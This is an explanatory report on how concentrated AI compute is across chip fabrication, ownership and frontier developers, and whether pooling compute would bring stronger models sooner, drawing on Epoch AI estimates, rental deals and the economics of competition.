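# Concentrated AI compute: does it speed up frontier AI and raise catastrophic risk, or make a pause easier?

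## How concentrated is AI compute, and who controls it?

A small number of companies make, own and use most of the specialised chips that modern AI depends on. Some people who worry about powerful AI argue that this concentration brings more capable systems sooner and raises the chance of catastrophe. Others argue that it makes a pause easier, because a handful of owners and suppliers could agree to stop, or a government could make them stop, in a way that would not be possible with thousands of scattered owners. Both arguments assume that compute is concentrated, but the degree of concentration differs a good deal between the factories that make the chips, the companies that own them and the laboratories that train models on them.

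### Terms and units

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run AI. It can be counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Real performance also depends on memory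 and software, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 15 days on 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, which is about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. With ten times as many chips, it would take a day and a half if the developer could keep them all running at 40% of peak speed.

AI developers use the same fleet of chips for training, which creates or improves a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users or for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the run that produces a new flagship model uses a fairly small share of a developer's compute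 over the year.

A pause here means a temporary halt to training above a stated level. It is unilateral if one developer stops alone, coordinated if several stop together, and imposed if a state orders it.

### From lithography machines to chips

The supply chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Printing the finest patterns requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Nikon and Canon compete with it only in older kinds of lithography. EUV lithography is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that few actors control and that others cannot easily get around.

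TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses ASML's machines to make chips that other companies design. Four of its customers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, accounted for about 97% of the AI compute sold by the five largest designers in the fourth quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Huawei accounted for the other 3%. US rules bar it from using TSMC, and it relies on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, for new chips. TSMC therefore makes nearly all AI chips fabricated outside China. The only other candidates, Samsung and Intel, also own advanced factories but make far fewer AI chips.

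High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Three companies supply it in quantity: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK hynix was the largest in 2025, with somewhat more than half the market by most industry counts. A processor without this memory is of little use for large models, so a shortage at these three firms can limit every chip designer's output.

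Chip design is less concentrated than fabrication, but Nvidia still dominates it. Voronoi attributes 2.96 million H100e to Nvidia in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total. Google followed with 976,000 (about 22%), then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Nvidia's share of all AI compute ever sold is similar. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's cumulative sales at over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, out of about 20 million worldwide.

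These are estimates, and some are rough. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for particular chips span about a factor of two. Its Nvidia figures are based on reported revenue and direct disclosures, while its Amazon figures are based on indirect evidence. The count also omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, whose volumes are small. These uncertainties probably don't affect Nvidia's first place or Google's second, but they could change the order of the three smaller sellers. If Amazon's number were twice as high, it would be well above AMD's but still less than half of Google's.

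### Who owns the chips

Most AI chips are in the data centres of hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held compute equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provided the equivalent of nearly 4 million of those. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total between them, less than each of the leading American hyperscalers. This figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The remaining compute, roughly a quarter of the total, belonged to everyone else, including SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly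 xAI), and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Epoch AI reaches these figures by dividing total chip sales among buyers. Nvidia says its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch splits that half among them using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It assigns all of Google's and Amazon's custom chips to Google and Amazon. These chips help explain why ownership is more concentrated than Nvidia's customer base, since a hyperscaler that designs its own chips adds to its stock without competing for Nvidia's output.

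There are two reasons for some caution about the upward trend. Nvidia reported that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, and that the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue fell to slightly over 50%. The ownership estimate also ends in December 2025. If the world's stock of chips triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of the chips at the end of the year will be newer than the estimate, which could shift the 71% share by several points in either direction.

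Epoch AI uses "ownership" loosely, attributing chips to companies without strict legal criteria. Some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, and others serve as collateral for loans. Microsoft rents part of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers. In such a case, one firm may hold legal title to a chip, another may sell access to it and a third may run its program on it, each with some power to switch the chip off.

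### Who uses them

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute that the five American frontier developers with the most compute had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates exclude Chinese developers, some of which produce competitive models with far fewer chips. The table also includes rougher estimates for a year earlier.

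| Developer | Dec 2024, median H100e | Dec 2025, median H100e | Dec 2025, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

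The intervals vary in width because the quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases mirrored Nvidia's sales, with a delay of some months. The mix of chips matters because newer ones provide more compute per gigawatt. An H100 in a working server draws about 1,450 watts, while a newer GB200 draws about 2,090 but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides about 75% more compute. A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by market rental prices, gives 1.64 million H100e, close enough to the first result to support it.

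No such disclosure exists for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of compute. This is weak evidence because it comes from a rival, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending, only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, suggests a wider gap between the two companies. In support of the estimate, Epoch AI can point to a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, that held about 470,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

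For Google DeepMind the calculation runs downward from the parent company. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running, or 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, which works out at 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million. The guesses are the soft part. Meta's number depends on a similar judgement about how much of its fleet serves frontier AI and how much recommends posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI is the easiest to count, because most of its chips sit in two known sites near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. (The institute's technical documentation gives it 635,000 H100e, slightly more than the launch announcement, and the difference does not affect the totals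 below.)

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but new chips take weeks or months to ship and install. Assuming a one-quarter delay, about 16 million were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers therefore used about 31% of the compute sold, or 38% of the compute in operation. Assuming a two-quarter delay would cut the operating total to 12 million and raise the share to about half, though it would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta because they depend on the same delay.

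Uncertainty in the estimates of the developers' compute is too small to explain the gap between their share and the hyperscalers'. If all five estimates were at the top of their intervals, they would sum to 8.8 million H100e, or 55% of the operating fleet, which is still well short of the 71% that five hyperscalers own. All five estimates are also unlikely to be too low.

So ownership is more concentrated than frontier use. The same hyperscalers own much of the compute that frontier developers do not use, and they apply it to advertising, search and recommendation or rent it to other customers. According to Epoch AI, the remaining uses probably include language models from smaller developers, inference of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and AI for biology, video and robotics. A hyperscaler could move some of this capacity to frontier training if its contracts allowed it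 and the chips were suitable. Frontier developers' potential supply was therefore larger than the 31% or 38% they had.

The leading company's share falls at almost every step from lithography to model training, where no single company controls the compute. ASML sells all of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. Nvidia sells about two-thirds of AI compute, Google owns a quarter, and OpenAI, the largest user among the five, had 9% of what had been sold.

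### Renting from investors and rivals

Frontier developers mostly rent their chips from compute providers (companies that own AI chips and rent them out or use them). OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until it added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic through DeepMind, but in October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal to use a million of Google's custom chips, at a cost of perhaps $35 billion (Chivers, 2025, *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate*).

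SpaceX's AI developer, then called xAI, built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models, and at the end of 2025 the site supplied close to half of the developer's compute. In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. The price was $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud compute in 2025.

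Scarcity explains some of that price. The fee would come to about $6 per H100e-hour if it covered only Colossus 1, but it also covers a share of Colossus 2, which lowers the true rate by an unknown amount. The rate is easier to calculate for Google's agreement with SpaceX. From October 2026 Google is to rent 110,000 chips, probably also about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. Long contracts in August 2025 cost between $1.30 and $1.60. Google agreed to pay a competitor around three times the previous year's rate even though it owns more AI compute than any other company.

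The SpaceX deals also show how quickly compute can change users while the owner stays the same. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in the two sites. Renting to Anthropic, which was short of chips, left SpaceX's own developer with about 1.1 million, a fifth less. Ownership figures would not show this shift between frontier developers.

AI developers and the owners of the compute they rent depend on each other. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips, and may have used more than half of all the Trainium2 capacity in operation at the end of 2025. Nvidia told its shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting compute from Nvidia's customers. An owner that cut off such a customer would lose a large part of its business. Its legal freedom to do so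 depends on contracts that the companies mostly keep private.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, an account of the company's filing for a stock-market listing in late 2026. The total includes about $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. Another $161 billion is for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. These leases, and Anthropic's plan to buy its own TPUs, would move the company part of the way from renting compute to owning it. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded its bookings in the third quarter of 2026, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

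Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is hard to say whose compute this is. Anthropic pays for the compute and books the revenue. At least before 2026, OpenAI neither paid for the compute Microsoft used this way nor booked the revenue, but received a 20% share of it. Epoch AI therefore counts this capacity for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, a choice that can change the totals by 10 to 25%. The developer may have no operational control over these chips and may be unable to switch them from inference to research, so they should be counted as the cloud company's when asking who could start or stop a training run.

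### How the shares are changing

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its electrical power tripled each year, and more efficient chips account for the rest of the growth. The world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

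The other four developers broadly fit the same pattern. By the table's totals, the five had 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later, a 4.2-fold increase. If the world's stock tripled to 20 million in that year, it began at about 6.7 million, and the five developers' share of compute sold rose from 22% to 31%. The earlier figure is uncertain, since the 2024 estimate for DeepMind alone runs from 214,000 to 775,000. Anthropic's compute appears to have grown the fastest, nearly sixfold, and SpaceXAI's the slowest, threefold.

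If a group's compute grows at a different rate from the world's, its share can change greatly within a few years. A group that starts with share *s* and multiplies its compute by *g* each year, while the world's is multiplied by *w*, will have a share of *s* × (*g*/*w*)ᵗ after *t* years. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a combined 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

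The result is sensitive to how fast the world's installed compute grows. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the compute of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, installed compute approaches the same growth rate, because older chips soon become a small part of the total. If the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3, the two developers pass half of it in two years and 80% in three.

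They may well not keep up a fourfold pace. OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow 2.5 times a year, down from three times before. Newer figures cover only spending. In November 2026, Josh You put OpenAI's spending growth at three times a year in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity. Chips have tended to deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, which would make capacity grow faster than spending. But rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and part of Anthropic's bill was a premium for capacity at short notice.

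Money is probably not the first limit developers will meet. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, cites Anthropic's build-out as evidence for this. The supply of chips is a firmer limit, because once a few developers use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as factories produce chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth from that point would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which it considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. Frontier use would by then be about as concentrated as ownership is now, and its growth would depend directly on TSMC, ASML and the three makers of memory.

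## Does putting compute in fewer hands bring stronger models sooner?

Concentration could bring stronger models sooner in three ways. One developer with a large pool of chips can do bigger training runs than several developers with small pools. A merged research programme could avoid repeating experiments that rivals now run in secret. Firms with large profits can also pay for data centres that smaller firms could not. The first two effects depend on who uses the compute, and the third depends on who owns it. Concentration among chip makers may instead delay stronger models, since a dominant seller can profit from producing fewer chips.

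### What a large cluster adds

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

run size = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 12,288 chips. The training used 35% of the chips' peak arithmetic, or just over 2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 months.

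Few developers would wait that long. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach nine months around 2027. After that, a developer could enlarge its runs only with more chips, faster chips or better utilisation.

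In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. This growth came from using both more chips and faster chips, with the number of chips in each system and the speed of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold a year.

Doubling the number of chips in a training run less than doubles its speed, because the chips have to communicate. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own part of the data. Before the next step, all the groups must combine the corrections they have calculated. If the model is very large, chips must also pass intermediate results to each other within a step. With more chips on the same amount of data, each has less arithmetic to do per step, but the exchange takes as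 long as before or longer, so the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting. A developer can give them more data per step, but beyond a certain point the extra data improves the model very little.

Chips wait longer for messages from chips that are farther away. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built to train its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 chips in several neighbouring buildings. A message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long to arrive as a message within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta's engineers wrote new communication software to cope with these delays, which shortened each training step by up to 12%.

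Other measurements suggest that the losses are manageable at the scale of thousands of chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that training for *Apertus*, a Swiss language model, kept about 80% of ideal efficiency on 4,096 chips. If the baseline is the smallest test, on 32 chips, then using 128 times as many chips made training about 102 times as fast. Software that places chips near those they communicate with most can also help. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) reports a 10.6% gain from such software on more than 9,600 chips.

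Memory shortages, as well as communication, can reduce utilisation. Zhai and colleagues' model was a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. In about 2.9% of steps, so much text went to the same sub-networks that some chips could run out of memory. In a test on 512 chips, one such crash wasted 284 seconds, or about 16 normal steps. Settings that avoided crashes limited utilisation to 24.6%, compared with 30% for riskier settings. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for the first and longest stage of training, or 18% including restarts. A developer whose utilisation fell from 35% to 21% would lose as much computing as if it had switched off 40% of its chips.

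These figures come from different chips and models, so they don't show how utilisation falls with size alone. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) compared cluster sizes directly and found that communication takes up a larger share of training time as clusters grow and as chips get faster. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that, with 2024 technology, utilisation starts to fall for runs above 10²⁸ FLOP and runs above 10³¹ FLOP are impossible. Faster networks and larger batches would raise both limits.

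OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, run at 35% utilisation for 100 days, would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP. A merged fleet several times as large would therefore fall in the range where this model predicts losses. It would also have different kinds of chips spread across many places, and training across distant sites has its own drawbacks.

### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs take a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared each company's spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in a year, and MiniMax spent $141 million. The final runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI,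 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

The shares are rough estimates. The cost of a run depends on utilisation, which Denain and Wu assumed to be between 15% and 35% for the main stage of training, and on rental prices, which they assumed to be between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

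OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. Including that, final training runs took roughly 7% of its total compute spending. OpenAI could have made those runs 3.5 times as large without more chips by raising their share to about a quarter, although it would have had to cut experiments or service to users. So the number of chips a developer has only loosely limits the size of its largest training run.

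A developer that gets more compute may not use more of it to train its next model. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the model before it, although OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to competition, because OpenAI was under pressure to release and scaling up the later stages of training would have taken longer. In this case, competition brought a model out sooner but probably made it weaker than it could have been.

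A larger pool of compute therefore matters at least as much for experiments as for the final run. It also suits some kinds of training better than others. Reflection AI used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The chips that generated the attempts did not have to stay synchronized with those that updated the model. The model's scores were still rising when the run ended.

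### What a merger would gain

Suppose that the five American frontier developers had merged their fleets in December 2025. Their 6.13 million H100e would have been about 3.5 times OpenAI's 1.74 million. If OpenAI's fleet keeps growing fourfold a year, it would reach the size of the merged fleet on its own after

ln 3.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.91 years, or about 11 months.

Algorithmic progress (better methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability) reduces the advantage. If better methods triple every year what a developer gets from each chip, its effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. A 3.5-fold jump then equals about six months of growth (ln 3.5 / ln 12 ≈ 0.51 years).

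The table applies the same calculation to other pools. The last row covers every chip the five hyperscalers owned, including those running advertising, serving cloud customers or awaiting installation.

| Pool, December 2025 | Size relative to OpenAI's fleet | Lead if only compute grows (4× a year) | Lead with algorithmic progress (12× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 6 months | 3 months |
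| All five developers | 3.5 | 11 months | 6 months |
| All five, if utilisation falls from 35% to 21% | 2.1 | 6 months | 4 months |
| All chips owned by the five hyperscalers | 8.1 | 18 months | 10 months |

The merger brings progress forward once but doesn't speed it up afterwards. If the merged fleet also grows fourfold a year, it stays 11 months ahead of where OpenAI would have been. That lead might narrow, because the merged fleet would reach the limit set by chip production sooner than OpenAI would have alone. If the fleet quadruples each year while the world's stock of chips triples, it would reach that limit in about four years.

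The example favours the merger by assuming that the merged developer can use every chip equally well, keeps the same split between research and inference, and loses no time to the merger itself. Errors in the fleet estimates matter less than these assumptions. If DeepMind's fleet were at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the merged fleet would be 2.8 times the largest single fleet, and the lead from compute alone would be about nine months.

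Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, reached a similar result from older data. They calculated that consolidation would multiply the compute behind the largest American project four- or fivefold and bring scaling forward by about a year. They also noted that extra chips cannot remove delays between steps that must happen in order. Developers usually test a method at several intermediate sizes before risking a full run on it, and GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected.

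The six-month figure may be too low in the long run, because compute is also needed for the experiments that produce better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. If human researchers are included as an input, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead. On these assumptions, a merged fleet would give a lead of about six months at first, approaching the full 11 months as its larger experiments led to better methods. The long-run gain would be smaller if OpenAI was already learning from its rivals' experiments.

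The gain can also be measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a figure from Epoch AI's work of about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. At that rate, the merger would add about 8 points, compared with 16 for a full year of 12-fold growth. This conversion assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but the most important one, the transformer design behind modern language models, seems to help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the older networks transformers replaced needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If future methods follow the same pattern, the largest fleets will gain the most from them.

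### Duplicated research and independent ideas

Five developers that keep their results secret will sometimes all run the same experiment. Experiments use most of their research compute, so this duplication could waste a lot of it, but nobody outside the companies knows how much their experiments overlap.

Growth economists represent duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research output contributes to progress in proportion to its λth power. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. A merger would remove at most part of this loss. Two teams in the same company can also pursue the same idea at once, and some repetition is useful because it catches mistakes.

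Developers also learn much from each other without merging. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals followed within months, some with several times less training compute. They still had to do much of the work themselves. MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, even though both can learn from the leaders. A merger would therefore save some repeated work, but less than the number of separate laboratories suggests.

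Whether more compute speeds up research also depends on how easily compute can replace researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but the result depends on the economic model used. In a version that accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for frontier-scale experiments, compute and researchers hardly substitute for each other. If that version is right, pooling chips without adding researchers would help little, but a merger of AI companies would combine both and could run larger experiments than any of the companies could alone.

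Separate teams may be more likely to try different approaches. Suppose five teams each try a different approach, and each approach independently has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A merged laboratory could fund all five, but its leaders might share the same blind spots and choose five versions of one idea. However, dividing a fixed amount of compute among five teams leaves each with smaller experiments, which can fail to reveal an idea that works only at scale.

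The record doesn't show which effect is larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google produced many of the most notable advances, including transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and data) and reasoning models. This suggests that large budgets help. But compute-poor laboratories have contributed too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with much less compute, devised a more memory-efficient form of the transformer and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. A developer with a very large training run may also prefer proven methods, because a failed run would be so expensive.

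*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs these effects for a merger of all Western projects. It concludes that pooling compute would speed up development but bureaucracy and reduced innovation would slow it down, so the net effect is unclear. It offers no data on the size of either effect. In the calculation above, a merged laboratory whose research ran 30% slower because of bureaucracy would lose its 11-month lead in about three years, because the delay grows every year while the gain from pooling comes only once.

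### Market power and the incentive to hurry

Standard economics gives a reason to expect less compute when few firms sell it. A seller with many competitors has to accept the market price, so it produces every chip it can sell above cost. A dominant seller knows that each extra chip lowers the price of all the others, so it makes fewer and charges more. If it charges twice its cost, a buyer with a fixed budget gets half as many chips as it would at cost. If the buyer's compute grows fourfold a year, this is a six-month delay.

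On the same scale, the 30% rise in chip-hour prices in early 2026 delays a developer with a fixed budget by about two months. Epoch AI says demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused the rise. Market power would be a better explanation if suppliers had held back capacity they could have used. When factories and data centres are full, a high price affects who gets the chips but has little effect on how many there are. Nvidia's dominance could still reduce supply over several years if Nvidia ordered fewer chips from TSMC than competing designers would have. Google and Amazon now use custom chips in large numbers, which limits how much Nvidia could reduce supply.

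A dominant developer may also be in less of a hurry. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in 1962. If a company earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $15 billion from a better one, the better model adds only $5 billion a year, because it replaces profits the company already has. A newcomer that took over the whole market with the same model would gain the full $15 billion.

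Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the threat of a newcomer can reverse this. If the company's profits would fall to $4 billion once a rival had the better model, developing that model first is worth $11 billion a year. A large company with close rivals therefore has good reason to hurry. The frontier developers of 2026 are much more like that company than like a secure monopolist, which could safely wait.

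Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined the two incentives in 2005. In their theory, competition drives innovation when firms are close together, because each can escape its rivals by moving ahead. When one firm is far in front, more competition discourages the others, who would earn little even if they caught up. Their data on British companies between 1973 and 1994 fitted an inverted U, with patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, peaking at intermediate levels of competition. But when Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American companies, he found that innovation declined slightly as competition increased.

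Research on single industries is also divided. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon modeled the market for computer processors, in which Intel had one serious rival, AMD. They estimated that without AMD, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster, but higher prices would have cost buyers $12 billion a year. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to offer something better to sell to people who already own one. This reasoning applies more to Nvidia than to OpenAI, whose customers pay by the month or by use.

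The history of Bell Labs suggests that concentration can also slow innovation. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced the Bell telephone company to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and three co-authors found that later innovation building on those patents rose by about 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. Much of that gain came from access to ideas that one company had controlled. A merged AI developer that kept its methods secret would also withhold ideas from others.

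None of this work covers an industry where one experiment can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is weak evidence about the size of any effect in AI. But it suggests that the number of developers matters less than whether the leader feels threatened. Aghion's theory predicts that effort is near its highest when five developers are at similar levels. Merging all five would remove most of the competitive pressure, because the merged company's only rivals would be smaller American companies and Chinese developers.

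### Finance, demand and lead times

Hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the industry's spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Companies with large profits from search, advertising and cloud services could pay for much of this without having to borrow. But by 2026 the spending was taking up most of the leading hyperscalers' operating profits, so this advantage has begun to shrink.

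The timing suggests that demand, rather than cheap capital, led the build-out. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after ChatGPT showed that people would use language models. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed for several more gigawatts of computing capacity. Rental prices also suggest that demand led, because a build-out led by cheap capital would probably have caused a glut of chips and falling prices.

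Still, a data centre that opened in 2025 usually needed a decision in 2023 or 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic had enough revenue to pay for it themselves. Outside investors can be cautious about bets of this size. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI argued in mid-2025 that uncertain returns lead investors to expand in stages, checking the results of each before paying for the next. A hyperscaler that spends its own profits can skip some of those checks.

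AI supercomputers have grown more slowly when their owners had money but no customers. According to Pilz and colleagues, the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while those in the public sector grew 1.9-fold. Governments could have afforded larger machines, but they had no product to sell with them. Demand therefore probably started the build-out, and the hyperscalers' profits let supply respond faster than if each developer had needed to borrow, though nobody has estimated how much faster.

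However much money is available, new capacity takes time, and larger expansions take longer. Epoch AI estimates these lead times:

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
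| Upgrade an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The slowdown had not appeared by the end of 2025, when OpenAI's computing fleet had again grown about fourfold in a year. Determined builders can also finish faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

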